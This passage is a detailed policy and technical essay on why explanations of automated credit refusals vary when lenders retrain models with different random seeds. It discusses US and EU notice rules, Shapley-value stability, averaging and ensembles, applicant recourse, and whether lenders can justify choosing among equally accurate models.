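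The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology require compliance by 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in significant decisions, including those about lending. A consumer can ask for a plain-language explanation of the system's logic that shows how it processed their information to produce an output about them. This requirement resembles the Dun & Bradstreet test. Both concern the system the business used, so retraining it with a different seed could change the explanation.

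Few refused borrowers will benefit, however. The California Consumer Privacy Act, on which the regulations depend, exempts personal information that financial institutions handle under federal financial privacy law. It also exempts much of the information in credit reports. Most of the relevant data for an ordinary bank loan application would fall under one of these exemptions, so the California right is more likely to matter for jobs or housing than for credit.

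### Should the law ask for a justification instead?

Some critics think all these rights require the wrong thing. Górski argues that technical explanations serve the developers who invented them and create a "regulatory fiction" in which lenders comply on paper and consumers learn nothing they can use. In earlier studies, lawyers struggled to understand the output of SHAP and similar tools. The tools highlighted words that had influenced a model, whereas the lawyers were used to facts and chains of argument.

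Górski's alternative draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how people arrive at a conclusion and how they justify it. The parties to a court case are entitled to the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but not to a description of the judge's brain activity or passing moods before the ruling. Górski compares a bank that buys a score with a Polish court that hears an expert. Just as the court can't simply report that the expert has decided the case, the bank shouldn't simply report that the score was too low. It should set out the facts of the application, the relevant legal and contractual provisions and the reasoning that leads from them to the refusal.

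Górski believes that existing law supports this reading, since the Consumer Credit Directive requires an explanation of the significance and effects of the automated processing as well as its logic. The Berlin data protection authority has taken a similar view of automated decisions under the GDPR.

Such a justification would vary less with the seed. Suppose the bank wrote that the applicant's debts take up half their income, that the loan would raise this to 60%, and that at that level a small loss of income often leads to missed payments. These statements would be true under both A and B, and the applicant would understand them better than a list of Shapley values.

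But the statement would also be true if debt had played only a small part in the decision, as it did under B. A skilled enough writer could justify most refusals from the facts in the file, and the Citibank employee who asked a colleague for reasons to record was looking for that kind of justification. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft the text, but warns that they can present false information as fact and proposes a layer of expert rules to support them. Even if those rules made every statement about the applicant correct, they would not guarantee that the stated facts had led to the refusal.

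The analogy with judges is also imperfect. A judge's stated reasons matter because a higher court can overturn a ruling they don't support. Lenders are mostly free to refuse credit, so a refused applicant who showed that the bank's argument was poor would not win the loan by doing so. A regulator can at least test an account of what the model did.

For these reasons a checkable account of the model has to come first. In CK's case, anyone could understand the firm's account, but it didn't match the decision. Someone could discover that only by comparing the account with the firm's actual profiling. A justification that nobody could compare with the model would have left her no better off.

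Mahale makes a related case for keeping records, but it concerns AI agents, not credit models, and doesn't address Górski's argument. An agent reaches a decision through a series of steps, such as looking something up and then acting on it, and chance can affect each one. Mahale simulated a four-step chain with a known structure and applied two defensible rules for finding the step responsible. One rule identifies the point at which the outcome became settled, which was the final action in all 60 runs. The other identifies the step whose own choice made the difference, which was the earlier lookup in 52 runs. Mahale concludes that a provider has to state which question it answered and record the random draws, because otherwise nobody can check the answer later.

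Credit models are an easier case because a lender can rerun any decision exactly if it keeps the finished model, its reference profile and its rule for dividing up joint effects.

Górski's demand for justification is valuable once a checkable account exists. An explanation shows what model A did with the applicant's data, but only a demand for justification raises the question of why the bank used A rather than an equivalent model B. The bank could not answer that question. It could point out that both models predict defaults well, but whether accurate prediction justifies refusing a particular person is a separate question.

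### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What triggers it | What the person can obtain | Does it apply to lenders in December 2026? | Could a new seed change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied | Yes | Yes, if the answer covers how the data counted |
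| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A consumer credit assessment that involves automated processing | The logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing | Yes, through national laws | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk system's output, where no other EU right covers it | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear, and probably not for existing systems | Yes for the main elements, no for the role |
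| Colorado's amended AI law | Use of AI to deny a loan or new account, with rules extending to loan servicing and debt collection | All the data used, and a way to correct them | No, from 1 January 2027 | Rarely, but it could change the effect of a correction |
| California's regulations | Technology that replaces human judgment in a significant decision | The logic that produced the output | No, from 1 January 2027, with broad exemptions for financial data | Yes |

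## Can lenders make the reasons stable, and at what cost?

Lenders can make stated reasons much steadier, but most ways of doing so lose detail or accuracy, or take extra work. Calculating Shapley values exactly often takes little compute and removes the randomness of the explanation software, but not that of training. Grouping related features hides many of the changes that retraining causes. Averaging over many retrained models makes the reasons steadier still, but the averaged reasons are accurate only if the averaged model also makes the decision.

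### Three properties that conflict

Caraker and colleagues prove that when two features are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance. It is stable if it is the same for every equivalent model, and complete if it orders every pair of features without ties.

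The proof uses models A and B from the earlier example, which score nearly everyone alike, though A gives debt-to-income three times the weight of income and B does the opposite. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say debt-to-income. If the ranking is stable, debt-to-income must also come first for B, but a faithful ranking would put income first there because B gives it more weight. Starting with income first leads to the same contradiction for A.

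Caraker and colleagues conclude that a lender can have any two of faithfulness, stability and completeness, and they recommend giving up completeness by reporting ties. Their definitions don't quite support this. If a faithful ranking must reproduce every difference in importance, a tie between debt-to-income and income misrepresents model A, so faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness. A tie is faithful only in the weaker sense that it never reverses the model's order. This matters for notices because they must accurately describe the model that made the decision.

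Regulation B doesn't require lenders to rank their reasons, so when two features swap ranks, the notice changes only if one of them moves on or off the list.

### When do two features change places?

The proof assumes that some equivalent models rank the two features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues derive this from three conditions: the two features are interchangeable in the data, the training method treats all columns alike, and training involves chance. Each feature then ranks higher in half of all retrainings. But correlated features aren't necessarily interchangeable, and a training method that treats columns alike will still favour the more informative one, so these conditions don't support their claim that the problem is inescapable at any correlation above zero.

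The table, from their simulations, gives the share of pairs of retrained boosted-tree models that ranked two features in opposite orders. The columns show the difference between the features' true effects, so 0.2 means effects such as 1.1 and 0.9.

| Correlation | No difference | Difference of 0.2 | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
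| 0.8 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

Equally important features changed places about half the time at every correlation, even 0.5. Stronger correlation mainly makes features with larger differences in importance change places too. The lower rows may overstate how often this happens, because other simulations in the same paper produced no swaps at a correlation of 0.9 with a difference of 0.2, or at 0.95 with a difference of 1.0.

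### Do credit data meet the conditions?

Caraker and colleagues use income and debt-to-income as their example, and put the correlation between them in lending data at 0.7 to 0.85 without citing a source. At 0.7, their table shows the two features swapping places only if they matter almost equally. They also trained 25 boosted-tree models on 10,000 simulated credit files in which the correlation was 0.99. Income and debt-to-income swapped places in two of the 25 models (8%), although in their introduction they put the figure at roughly half.

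The closest match in real data comes from 32,581 loans made through Lending Club. Loan size and the ratio of loan size to the borrower's income correlate at 0.58, and the borrower's age and length of credit history correlate at 0.86. The features in each pair never swapped ranks, because one was clearly more important than the other.

Features that swap places are often repeated measurements of the same thing. In the Taiwanese card data, the amounts billed in different months have correlations of up to 0.95. Two of those monthly bills still swapped places 16% of the time after Caraker and colleagues averaged 25 models.

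The study found instability in 52 of 77 public datasets. But it counted a dataset as unstable if just one pair of correlated features swapped places more than 10% of the time, however little the pair mattered. In the German credit data, the pair was the applicant's type of job and whether they had a telephone. Neither was among the four most important features, so the swaps would have changed few notices.

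These rankings are also averages over many people, whereas a notice is about one. Caraker and colleagues argue that one person's ranking must be at least as unstable on average, because averaging over people smooths out noise. But they treat the gap between the two features as the same for everyone, when it is much wider for someone with heavy debts and an ordinary income.

### Calculating the shares exactly

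A lender can stop the explanation software from adding randomness by using the whole reference group and every combination of factors instead of a sample. This takes little computation if there are only a few factors. The nonprofit research group FinRegLab developed its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) with large banks. FinRegLab reports there that lenders often explain boosted trees with a version of SHAP designed for that type of model, but exact values can still take a lot of computation, so many lenders approximate them.

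Exact calculation helps more when most of the variation comes from the explanation software rather than from retraining. Caraker and colleagues trained a neural network on medical records from 569 patients, kept it fixed and reran the explanation software 20 times with different reference records. With 50 reference records per run, 11% of feature pairs were unstable, and with 200 only 4% were. Retraining the network 20 times made 87% unstable. But Hwang and colleagues found that the software was the larger source of variation on large datasets, so exact calculation may help a lender with millions of accounts more than it would have helped with the medical data.

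A lender that has to sample can still measure how unstable its explanations are. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, rerun the explanation software many times on one fixed model and record how widely each feature's share varies. They then find the largest number of top features whose ranges hardly overlap. A lender that found only two clearly separated reasons would know that the third could change from run to run.

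The tests used four datasets, none of them about lending, with 50 runs for each of 50 cases. On two datasets, SHAP's shares barely changed between runs. But the measure scores only repeatability, so software that returned the same wrong list every time would get a perfect score. The risk is real, because Hwang and colleagues got steady but divergent lists when they replaced random reference records with cluster centres.

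### Grouping related features

Grouping works because Shapley values can be summed. If a new seed moves weight from one month's card balance to another's, the shift doesn't change the total for "recent card balances". Upstart, which uses AI to assess loan applications, describes this practice in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*. The company adds up the SHAP values within predefined groups of similar features, then ranks the groups by how much they counted against the applicant.

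FinRegLab gives the example of an applicant with four delinquency measures, which have shares of 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. Without grouping, they would take all four places on the notice. Grouped, they form one reason with a share of 0.7, which leaves room for high utilisation, large unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy.

Grouping related features could make reasons more stable, as a simulation of credit notices by Caraker and colleagues suggests. They used 10,000 applications, 25 boosted-tree models and five related income features: salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity. Of the 6,602 refused applicants, 43% got a different top reason depending on the model. That figure appears to count anyone whose top reason changed under any of the 25 models, a looser criterion than a difference between two models. The most common swap was between salary and bonus. Reporting all five features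 as "income" would have eliminated that swap and every other one within the group.

Grouping features makes the reasons less detailed. FinRegLab warns that correlation alone doesn't justify putting two features in one group, and that careless grouping can obscure how the model works. Two measures of recent card delinquency can share a reason without much loss to the applicant. Income and debts are harder to combine, because an applicant would have to check different records for each. FinRegLab suggests that a lender citing a debt-to-income ratio should consider telling the applicant whether high debts or low income did more to cause the refusal. That detail is more helpful to the applicant, but a new seed could change it.

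Upstart adds similar detail by checking whether an applicant's balances were too high or too low before choosing the wording. It has also been developing groups of features based on their meaning, which would not necessarily put correlated features together. Income and debts have different meanings, for example, so changing the seed could still shift weight between their groups. Upstart gives no figures on how stable its reasons are.

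Adding up shares can also hide a reason. If one feature in a group raises the applicant's score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the group's total is zero and the notice omits both. If the lender had kept the features separate, the first might have been a principal reason.

### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues' preferred remedy is to train many models that differ only in their seeds, calculate the Shapley values for each, and average the results. If two features have about the same average, the lender reports a tie.

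In simulations with ten independent trials, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features changed places from 16–19% to 3–4%. Resampling the data used to explain a single model did not change this rate, because resampling addresses only noise from the explanation software.

Two of their other results are weaker evidence than they seem. Each comes from averaging every model in the experiment, so there was no second average to compare it with. For the least stable pair in their main medical dataset, the rate fell from 30% with averages of 25 models to zero with averages of 50, but the experiment had only 50 models. They also report that averaging 25 models made the top reason on every simulated credit notice stable, but that experiment had only 25 models.

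Their formula for the number of models needed is more informative:

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the two features' average importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap across seeds. This number of models keeps the chance of ranking the pair in the wrong order to about 5%. If the gap is half of $\sigma$, 11 models are enough. For the least stable medical pair, whose gap was about $0.15\sigma$, the lender would need about 120.

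Training the extra models may not cost much. On a dataset with 500 features, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models and checked every correlated pair in under two and a half minutes. Real credit files are larger, but boosted trees are generally quick to train. Validating, storing and monitoring 25 models would probably cost a bank more than training them.

Averaging changes only the explanation in this method, and the lender still scores applicants with one model. Caraker and colleagues present this as an advantage. For a refused applicant it is a serious defect, as the earlier example shows:

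| Feature | Share under A | Share under B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income excess | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Income shortfall | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Inquiries | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A two-reason notice based on the averages lists debt-to-income and income. Neither model would give that list, and it omits inquiries, the only reason both models share. If the lender had used model A to refuse the applicant, the notice would include the factor that counted least and omit a principal reason. Caraker and colleagues suggest telling the applicant that income and debt-to-income are "jointly the primary risk factors", and describe this as compliant. That statement would be false for model A, in which income had a third of the weight.

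The same list would be accurate if the lender had decided using the average of A and B. When a score is the average of several models' scores, each feature's Shapley value is the average of its values under those models. This holds only if the lender uses the same reference profile for every model, averages the applicant's own Shapley values with their signs, and explains the same score that it averaged. Caraker and colleagues average the size of each feature's effect over many people and ignore its direction, so their result can't serve as the list of reasons for any particular person.

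Deploying the average model also helps the applicant because correcting a mistaken entry for either debt-to-income or income would lead to approval, whereas under a single model only one of these corrections would. Either correction would lower the average score from 1.75 to 1.15, below the cut-off of 1.4.

Averaging models might not make the notice steadier, however. Suppose half of all seeds produce model A and the other half produce model B. Two lenders that each used a single model would send different two-reason notices 50% of the time. If each averaged 25 models, the notices would differ 58% of the time, because debt-to-income, income and inquiries would have nearly equal shares and a small imbalance between A and B models could push one off the list. With 250 models each, the rate would drop to about 2%. The three shares are unusually close in this example, but it shows that recourse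 can become stable long before the list of reasons does.

### Letting the models vote

A lender could also refuse to decide automatically when its models disagree. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2022) train a set of models from random starting conditions and apply a statistical test to their votes. The ensemble answers only if the majority is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and otherwise abstains. With ten models and a 5% significance level, at least nine would have to agree.

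"Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions" proves a limit on how often two ensembles that abstain when their models disagree too much can give conflicting answers. In its experiments, the ensembles gave consistent predictions and feature attributions, and on some datasets they abstained in as few as 1.5% of cases. At that rate, a lender with a million applications a year would have to review 15,000 manually. If an officer then refused the applicant, the notice would have to give the officer's reasons as well as any from the models.

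Voting stabilizes reasons less than it stabilizes decisions. In the earlier example, models A and B refuse the applicant with the same score but for different reasons, so an ensemble of the two would refuse unanimously. Brunet and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks, where agreement on a person's risk did not reliably predict agreement on the most influential features. A lender could also test whether the models agree on the reasons and send the case to an officer if they don't, but that would probably mean many more reviews.

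A vote is also harder to explain than an average. The lender refused the applicant because enough models put them over the cut-off, so a list of reasons based on the average score could miss what decided the vote. The lender would have to calculate how much each feature changed the share of models voting to refuse.

### Constraining or simplifying the model

Monotonic models prevent one kind of instability. If a rise in utilisation can only raise the risk, no seed can make utilisation count in an applicant's favour when it is higher than the reference applicant's. But two monotonic models can still divide the weight between correlated features differently, as the simple models A and B do.

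The constraint can also make the model less accurate. FinRegLab notes that models often learn that people who use very little of their credit are riskier than moderate users. A model that can only treat higher utilisation as worse would miss this. FinRegLab doesn't measure the loss in accuracy. Some banks it describes handle the trade-off by limiting complexity as a matter of policy, while others test how much each constraint reduces accuracy.

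Switching from boosted trees to ordinary logistic regression almost eliminates the effect of the seed, but lowers accuracy by about three points if Thackshanaramana's comparison of the two is a guide. Lenders can lose less accuracy by keeping the boosted trees and turning off their random sampling. The seed then has no effect, as Caraker and colleagues confirmed with 50 XGBoost models.

The models' rankings were still sensitive to the data. When Caraker and colleagues kept the seed fixed and trained 50 models on different random 80% samples of the records, 45 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable, compared with 67 when they varied only XGBoost's own sampling. A lender that removed all randomness from training would therefore still send some people different reasons whenever it updated its data.

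Shallower trees may help too, but the evidence conflicts. In the simulations of correlated features described earlier, the first-chosen feature's advantage was smaller in trees of depth 3 than in deeper trees. But across eight real datasets, very shallow trees with a high learning rate produced instability in six, while deep trees produced it in four.

Finally, a lender can drop all but one of a set of correlated features. FinRegLab gives the example of four nearly identical measures of an applicant's credit limits. A developer building a traditional model might keep two without knowing what distinct risk each captures, and lenders seldom document carefully what they left out. The reasons would then be stable only because a developer had made the arbitrary choice instead of the seed, and everyone had kept to it. But the choice is at least visible, and someone could be asked to defend it.

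### Reporting a range

A lender could keep its model unchanged and disclose that the reasons are uncertain. One method calculates a confidence interval for each feature's importance and ranks two features only if their intervals don't overlap. In Caraker and colleagues' simulations, the pairs it ranked switched order at most 3% of the time, but it left nearly half of the pairs unranked.

Caraker and colleagues also offer wording for a model's documentation, which includes the names of the correlated features, an estimate of how often their order changes and advice to treat them as interchangeable. This is useful to a bank's validators and examiners, who can ask for the underlying figures.

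The range of reasons across models would be less useful in a notice. A list of every feature that mattered in model A or model B would include debt-to-income, income and inquiries, which are all the features the models use. It would accurately show what the lender scored but would no longer identify the main reasons. With realistic models, a combined list would also soon exceed the four reasons that the CFPB considers useful. The notice should therefore still give the deployed model's reasons, and the lender should keep the range in its records.

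### How lenders test their reasons now

FinRegLab's banks already test whether reasons are accurate. The framework rejects one early approach, in which lenders took the reasons from a simpler model built to imitate the real one. It also refers to earlier tests in which FinRegLab and economists at Stanford changed the inputs that each explanation tool had identified as important, then measured how far and in which direction applicants' scores moved. Many tools based on SHAP performed well, but some other tools did not.

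The framework adapts that method to grouped reasons. The lender takes a refused applicant and one stated reason, and replaces all the values behind that reason with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant. The score should improve and the reason should drop down the list. The lender repeats this with several strong applicants and across many refusals. It can also test reasons that were not on the notice, to see whether replacing the values behind any of them improves the score more than replacing those behind the stated reasons.

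This test can reveal the interaction problem that Shanklin and colleagues identified. In their joint-penalty example, it would show that correcting an unlisted factor improves the score more than correcting either listed factor. But the test can't determine which list the lender should send.

The test can't reveal the effect of the seed, because the lender runs it on one finished model. If models A and B produced different notices, both would pass. FinRegLab regards some variation between models as normal. It expects a bank to be able to recreate its model from the data, which guards against lost records and software changes, but a bank could recreate the model exactly by reusing its original seed.

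Banks could measure the effect with tools they already have. Before replacing a model, some carry out a "swapset" analysis, which compares the applicants the old and new models would approve. They could run the same comparison on models trained with two different seeds and count the refused applicants whose reasons differ. Some lenders also track how often each reason appears, but that is a weaker check because opposite changes can cancel out. If the main reason changed from income to debt-to-income for 500 people and from debt-to-income to income for another 500, the totals would stay the same.

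## What may a refused applicant conclude from an accurate reason?

An accurate reason shows that a factor counted against the applicant in the model that scored them. It is weaker evidence that improving the factor would get them approved, and weaker still that the factor makes them a poor risk. On its own, it can't show that the refusal was right, and it can rarely show that it was wrong. Retraining the model with a new seed can undermine these broader conclusions, though the reason remains accurate about the old model.

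### "This factor counted against me"

The applicant can rely on this conclusion if they read it narrowly. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that both example methods in the commentary on Regulation B compare the applicant with an average of other applicants, not with the approval line. They therefore pick out the applicant's greatest deficiencies, which may not be the ones a small improvement would fix.

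Barocas and colleagues suggest that people may deserve to know which factor dominated a decision about them, even if they can't change that factor. A counterfactual that describes only the easiest route to approval could omit the factor that counted most against the applicant, and leave them believing that the result had been within their control.

The applicant can't tell from the reason alone which way a factor counted. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job and marks down those who have stayed five or more. Someone told only "length of employment" would probably assume they hadn't stayed long enough. The applicant also can't conclude that the unlisted factors were fine, because a notice that lists four factors may leave out a fifth that counted almost as much as the fourth.

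### "Improving it would help"

If the lender used a wrong figure, it can correct the figure and immediately rescore the application with the same model. A real improvement, such as paying down a card, takes months, and by then the lender may be using a different model.

Even if the model stays the same, reason-giving rests on assumptions that Barocas and colleagues think people overlook. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to twice their years in their current job, and approves anyone who reaches 60. Someone who earns $50,000 and has been in the job for three years scores 56, so an extra $4,000 of income would be enough. But if they move to a job that pays $55,000, their years drop to zero and their score falls to 55. If they stay another year and get a $2,000 raise, they score 60.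 Income was an accurate reason for the refusal, but the applicant could act on it by taking a better-paid job and still be refused.

A notice also doesn't list what an applicant should keep the same. In this example, the person who changed jobs may not have known that the lender considered length of employment.

Barocas and colleagues also question how lenders put different features on a common scale. Using one lender's data, a year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income, while using another's it might be equivalent to $10,000. This objection applies mainly to counterfactuals, which look for the smallest change and so need a way to compare changes in different features. Shapley values and scorecard points are already in units of the score, but those units don't measure effort. A particular applicant may barely be able to change a factor that accounts for a large share of the gap.

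Another assumption is that only credit is at stake. An applicant would have little reason to turn down a job with better health insurance just to protect their length of employment. A lender would have to learn much more about the applicant's life to account for such things in its reasons, and the applicant would lose some privacy.

The last group of assumptions concerns the model. If it isn't monotonic, an applicant who changes a feature in the right direction, but by too little or too much, may end up worse off. Lenders also set interest rates, so an applicant who learns how to get an expensive loan may learn nothing about how to get a cheaper one. The model may also change before the applicant reapplies.

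### When the lender retrains

Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, measured how many predictions change when an organisation such as a lender updates its model. For a large update, they trained one neural network on half of the data and another on all of it; for a small update, the first network had 95%. They also trained sets of equally good networks and counted the people on whom at least two networks in a set disagreed. The last column for each update in the table gives the share of changed predictions that belonged to those people. The developer could therefore have anticipated those changes.

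| Dataset | People on whom equally good models disagree | Changed by large update | Share foreseeable | Changed by small update | Share foreseeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 4.7% | 5.8% | 58% | 2.8% | 73% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 5.0% | 47% | 2.9% | 85% |
| Mortgages | 2.1% | 4.2% | 68% | 0.7% | 78% |

The networks' overall performance barely differed. Watson-Daniels and colleagues conclude that predictions are more sensitive to changes in the model than to new data, but for two of the three datasets the large update changed more predictions than differences between equally good networks did. The comparison is also uneven, because the first column counts a person if any two networks in a set disagree about them, while each update involves only two networks.

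A rate of 1% to 6% probably understates the risk for an applicant who is trying to qualify, because it covers everyone in the test data, including people whose scores were far from the cut-off. Someone who has improved just enough to qualify is close to the cut-off, so a small shift in the model can lead to another refusal.

Retraining can also change which improvements are enough for approval. In the earlier example, an applicant who cut their debt-to-income excess just enough to satisfy model A would still be refused under model B, because their score of 1.63 would be above the cut-off of 1.4. A safer plan is to bring both debt-to-income and income shortfall down from 1 to 0.7, which gives a score of 1.39 under either model. But this takes a total improvement of 0.6 instead of 0.39, and an applicant who has seen only A's reasons cannot know that the extra improvement is worthwhile.

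Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, argue that a model update can undo a person's efforts even if the population hasn't changed, because many models fit equally well. Earlier research had mostly blamed shifts in the data. In their hypothetical example, a job candidate learns that more experience would help and gains it, but the updated model wants another degree. Their experiment, on 2,779 applications to Canadian companies, measured whether different models gave the same answer, not whether candidates who followed advice succeeded. Changing only the seed caused less disagreement than also changing the features and training settings. A real update often changes all of these, so applicants probably face at least as much disagreement as the seed alone causes.

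No published study seems to have followed refused borrowers to see whether those who acted on their notices were approved when they reapplied. The closest evidence comes from tests like FinRegLab's, which can show that a listed factor affects the finished model's output. These tests can't show that a borrower is able to change that factor, or that changing it will improve the borrower's chances under the next model.

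Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who popularised counterfactual explanations, proposed that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. If the applicant makes the stated change, the lender must approve them, even if the model has since changed. Barocas and colleagues don't take a position on the proposal, but they see it as recognising that the advice may otherwise be useless by the time anyone has followed it. The proposal would suit an explanation like "had you earned $5,000 more, we would have approved you". It can't apply to an ordinary US notice, because a reason such as "utilisation" sets no target for the applicant to meet. It would also be costly for lenders if a recession had made the old model's approvals unsafe, so a promise would probably need an expiry date.

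### "I am a poor risk"

An applicant who reads "too many recent inquiries" might conclude that people with many inquiries tend not to repay, and that they themselves are a poor risk for that reason. But an accurate reason describes only the model, not how borrowers behave.

*Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020), written at the card lender Capital One, examines when an explanation of a model also reveals a pattern in the world. It draws on a tradition in the philosophy of science that treats robustness as a sign of reality. If several methods with different assumptions reach the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one assumption. Agreement also reduces the risk of error, since three independent methods that are each wrong 10% of the time will all be wrong in only one case in a thousand.

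By this standard, explanations that vary among equally good models are poor evidence about the world. Hancox-Li cites research on the data behind COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Among models of nearly equal accuracy, those that relied more on race relied less on criminal history. Someone who saw only one of these models might wrongly conclude that race or criminal history hardly mattered. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the relative importance of features such as inquiries, delinquencies and utilisation differed among equally accurate models.

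Some reasons still meet the standard. In Lin and Wang's hundred models of Taiwanese card accounts, the credit limit was always the most or second most important feature, so its importance doesn't depend on the seed. In Brunet and colleagues' experiments, factors often appear on the list under only some seeds. Such a factor gives much weaker grounds for a conclusion about borrowers.

Agreement between seeds is still less convincing than agreement between scientific methods. A hundred retrained models share the same records, features and algorithm, so if the data misrepresent some group of borrowers, all of the models will probably repeat the mistake. Hancox-Li leaves open how far equally good models count as independent, but models that differ only in their seeds must count as independent to a very small degree. If they disagree about a factor, the applicant has good reason to doubt that it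 matters in the way one model suggests, whereas agreement shows only that the seed wasn't responsible for the explanation.

A lender could reply that its notice describes one model and makes no claim about the world. This is a correct defence of the notice's accuracy, since the law requires no more. Hancox-Li also accepts it for audiences such as experienced data scientists, who know that developers discard many good models and wouldn't expect to hear about each one. But Hancox-Li thinks that giving a layperson a single explanation of a decision that affects their life is "a form of miseducation". People tend to take an explanation of a refusal as a justification for it, and they expect a justification to rest on real patterns, such as the tendency of people who have repaid before to do so again.

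The history of the US notice supports Hancox-Li on this point. Barocas and colleagues quote a passage from the legislative record in which lawmakers expected refused applicants to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient", which is a fact about the applicant. Lawmakers were picturing the standards of creditors in the 1970s, and probably didn't imagine that one lender could have a hundred equally good standards and apply whichever it happened to train.

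The refusal is usually better evidence about risk than the stated reason is. Models A and B give the earlier applicant the same score for different reasons. So the applicant has some grounds to think that lenders with similar data would also see a high risk, but weaker grounds to blame the refusal on debt.

A high score doesn't mean that the applicant would have defaulted, either. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish three decisions. A lender that could see the future would approve exactly those who will repay. A lender that knew the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's features would approve those above its cut-off. A real lender has only an estimate of that probability, based on records that may contain mistakes. In the Wells Fargo demonstration, the refused applicant had an estimated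 29.4% chance of default. If that estimate was correct, about seven in ten such applicants would have repaid.

### "The lender was right to refuse"

If many models are equally accurate, accuracy can't explain why a lender used one rather than another. Until recently, a lender could defend its choice by saying that it had picked the most accurate model, but Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that this defence falsely assumed there was only one. They describe the result as a "crisis in justifiability".

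The problem takes two forms. An equally accurate model might have approved the applicant, who can then ask why the lender didn't use it. Or every such model might refuse them, but some would have offered an easier way to qualify. Black and colleagues imagine an applicant who accepts that the stated reason is correct but finds it hard to act on, and asks why the lender chose the model that made it harder for them to qualify. The applicant with the mistaken debt-to-income entry could ask this of a lender that had deployed model B.

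Black and colleagues read the two US credit statutes as requiring lenders to explain a decision, but to justify their method only when they face a claim of discriminatory effects, a kind of claim that Regulation B no longer recognises. They suggest that the duty to explain was also an indirect way of getting lenders to have good reasons, because a strange reason would prompt awkward questions. But a change of seed seldom produces strange reasons. Debt-to-income and income both look sensible, and an applicant given either would have no cause to ask why it wasn't the other.

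Black and colleagues write that an equally accurate model that would reverse the decision always exists. This overstates how many people can complain that another model would have approved them. Such a model always exists only in a trivial sense, because a developer could add an exception for a single applicant to the deployed model and barely change its measured accuracy. That gives someone with a recent bankruptcy no grounds for complaint. Black and colleagues concede in a footnote that finding such a model in practice is another matter. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a better test, which counts only models that the lender's own selection process could have produced. Under a test like that, only a minority could make this complaint. In Watson-Daniels and colleagues' ordinary networks, no more than about 5% of people got conflicting predictions from equally good models. Many more could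 probably complain about the route to approval, since reasons change much more often than decisions.

*Human decisions vary too.* Two loan officers who read the same file may well disagree, and nobody thinks a refused applicant has a right to the more generous one. The legal scholar Pauline Kim similarly argues that nobody is entitled to have a particular model chosen over an equally accurate alternative, a point Black and colleagues discuss.

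This reply shows that seeds don't create a new kind of unfairness, but it is a weak justification. Congress passed the notice requirement partly because it distrusted loan officers' judgment, so "no worse than an officer" is a low standard. An applicant can also argue with an officer, who may change their mind. And officers' quirks tend to differ, so an applicant refused by one may do better with the next, whereas a deployed model gives the same answer at every branch.

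A fixed model applies one rule to everyone, so two applicants with identical files get identical decisions. This is an advantage over loan officers because it rules out favouritism and bad moods. But it doesn't answer a refused applicant who is asking why the lender uses that rule.

The lender could say that it had to use some rule, and that picking one at random from equally good candidates is fair. Black and colleagues partly agree. They distinguish an arbitrary choice, which a lender makes without thought or without realising there was a choice, from a random one, which it deliberately leaves to chance. A random choice can be fair, as when an authority allocates public housing by lottery among equally needy people. Black and colleagues also suggest that private lenders might each pick a model at random from a set that meets documented criteria, so that they don't all refuse the same people.

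But a lender that follows this suggestion could end up with the same model as one that never thought about seeds, and refuse the same applicant for the same reasons. The main benefit to the applicant is that the lender has had to compare the candidate models, and could have discarded those that were worse in ways accuracy doesn't measure. The final draw among the good models that remain is as much a matter of chance as the seed was. So a refused applicant has a stronger complaint if nobody checked what was being left to chance than if chance merely played a part.

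*Near the cut-off, some arbitrariness is unavoidable*, because any cut-off separates people who are almost the same. If a new seed moves one applicant from 1.39 to 1.41 and another from 1.41 to 1.39, the lender has swapped two people with nearly equal claims to a loan, and neither has much to complain about except bad luck.

The reply works for those cases, but not for all. Freiesleben and colleagues describe two ways in which equally good models can disagree about a person. Their estimates may all lie close to the cut-off, on either side of it, or they may be far apart, which means that the data don't determine how risky someone like this is. The corrected debt-to-income entry gives scores of 0.85 and 1.45, which is the second situation. The lender doesn't know how risky this applicant is, rather than knowing that they are borderline, and it could discover this uncertainty by training a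 few more models.

### When does an arbitrary refusal wrong someone?

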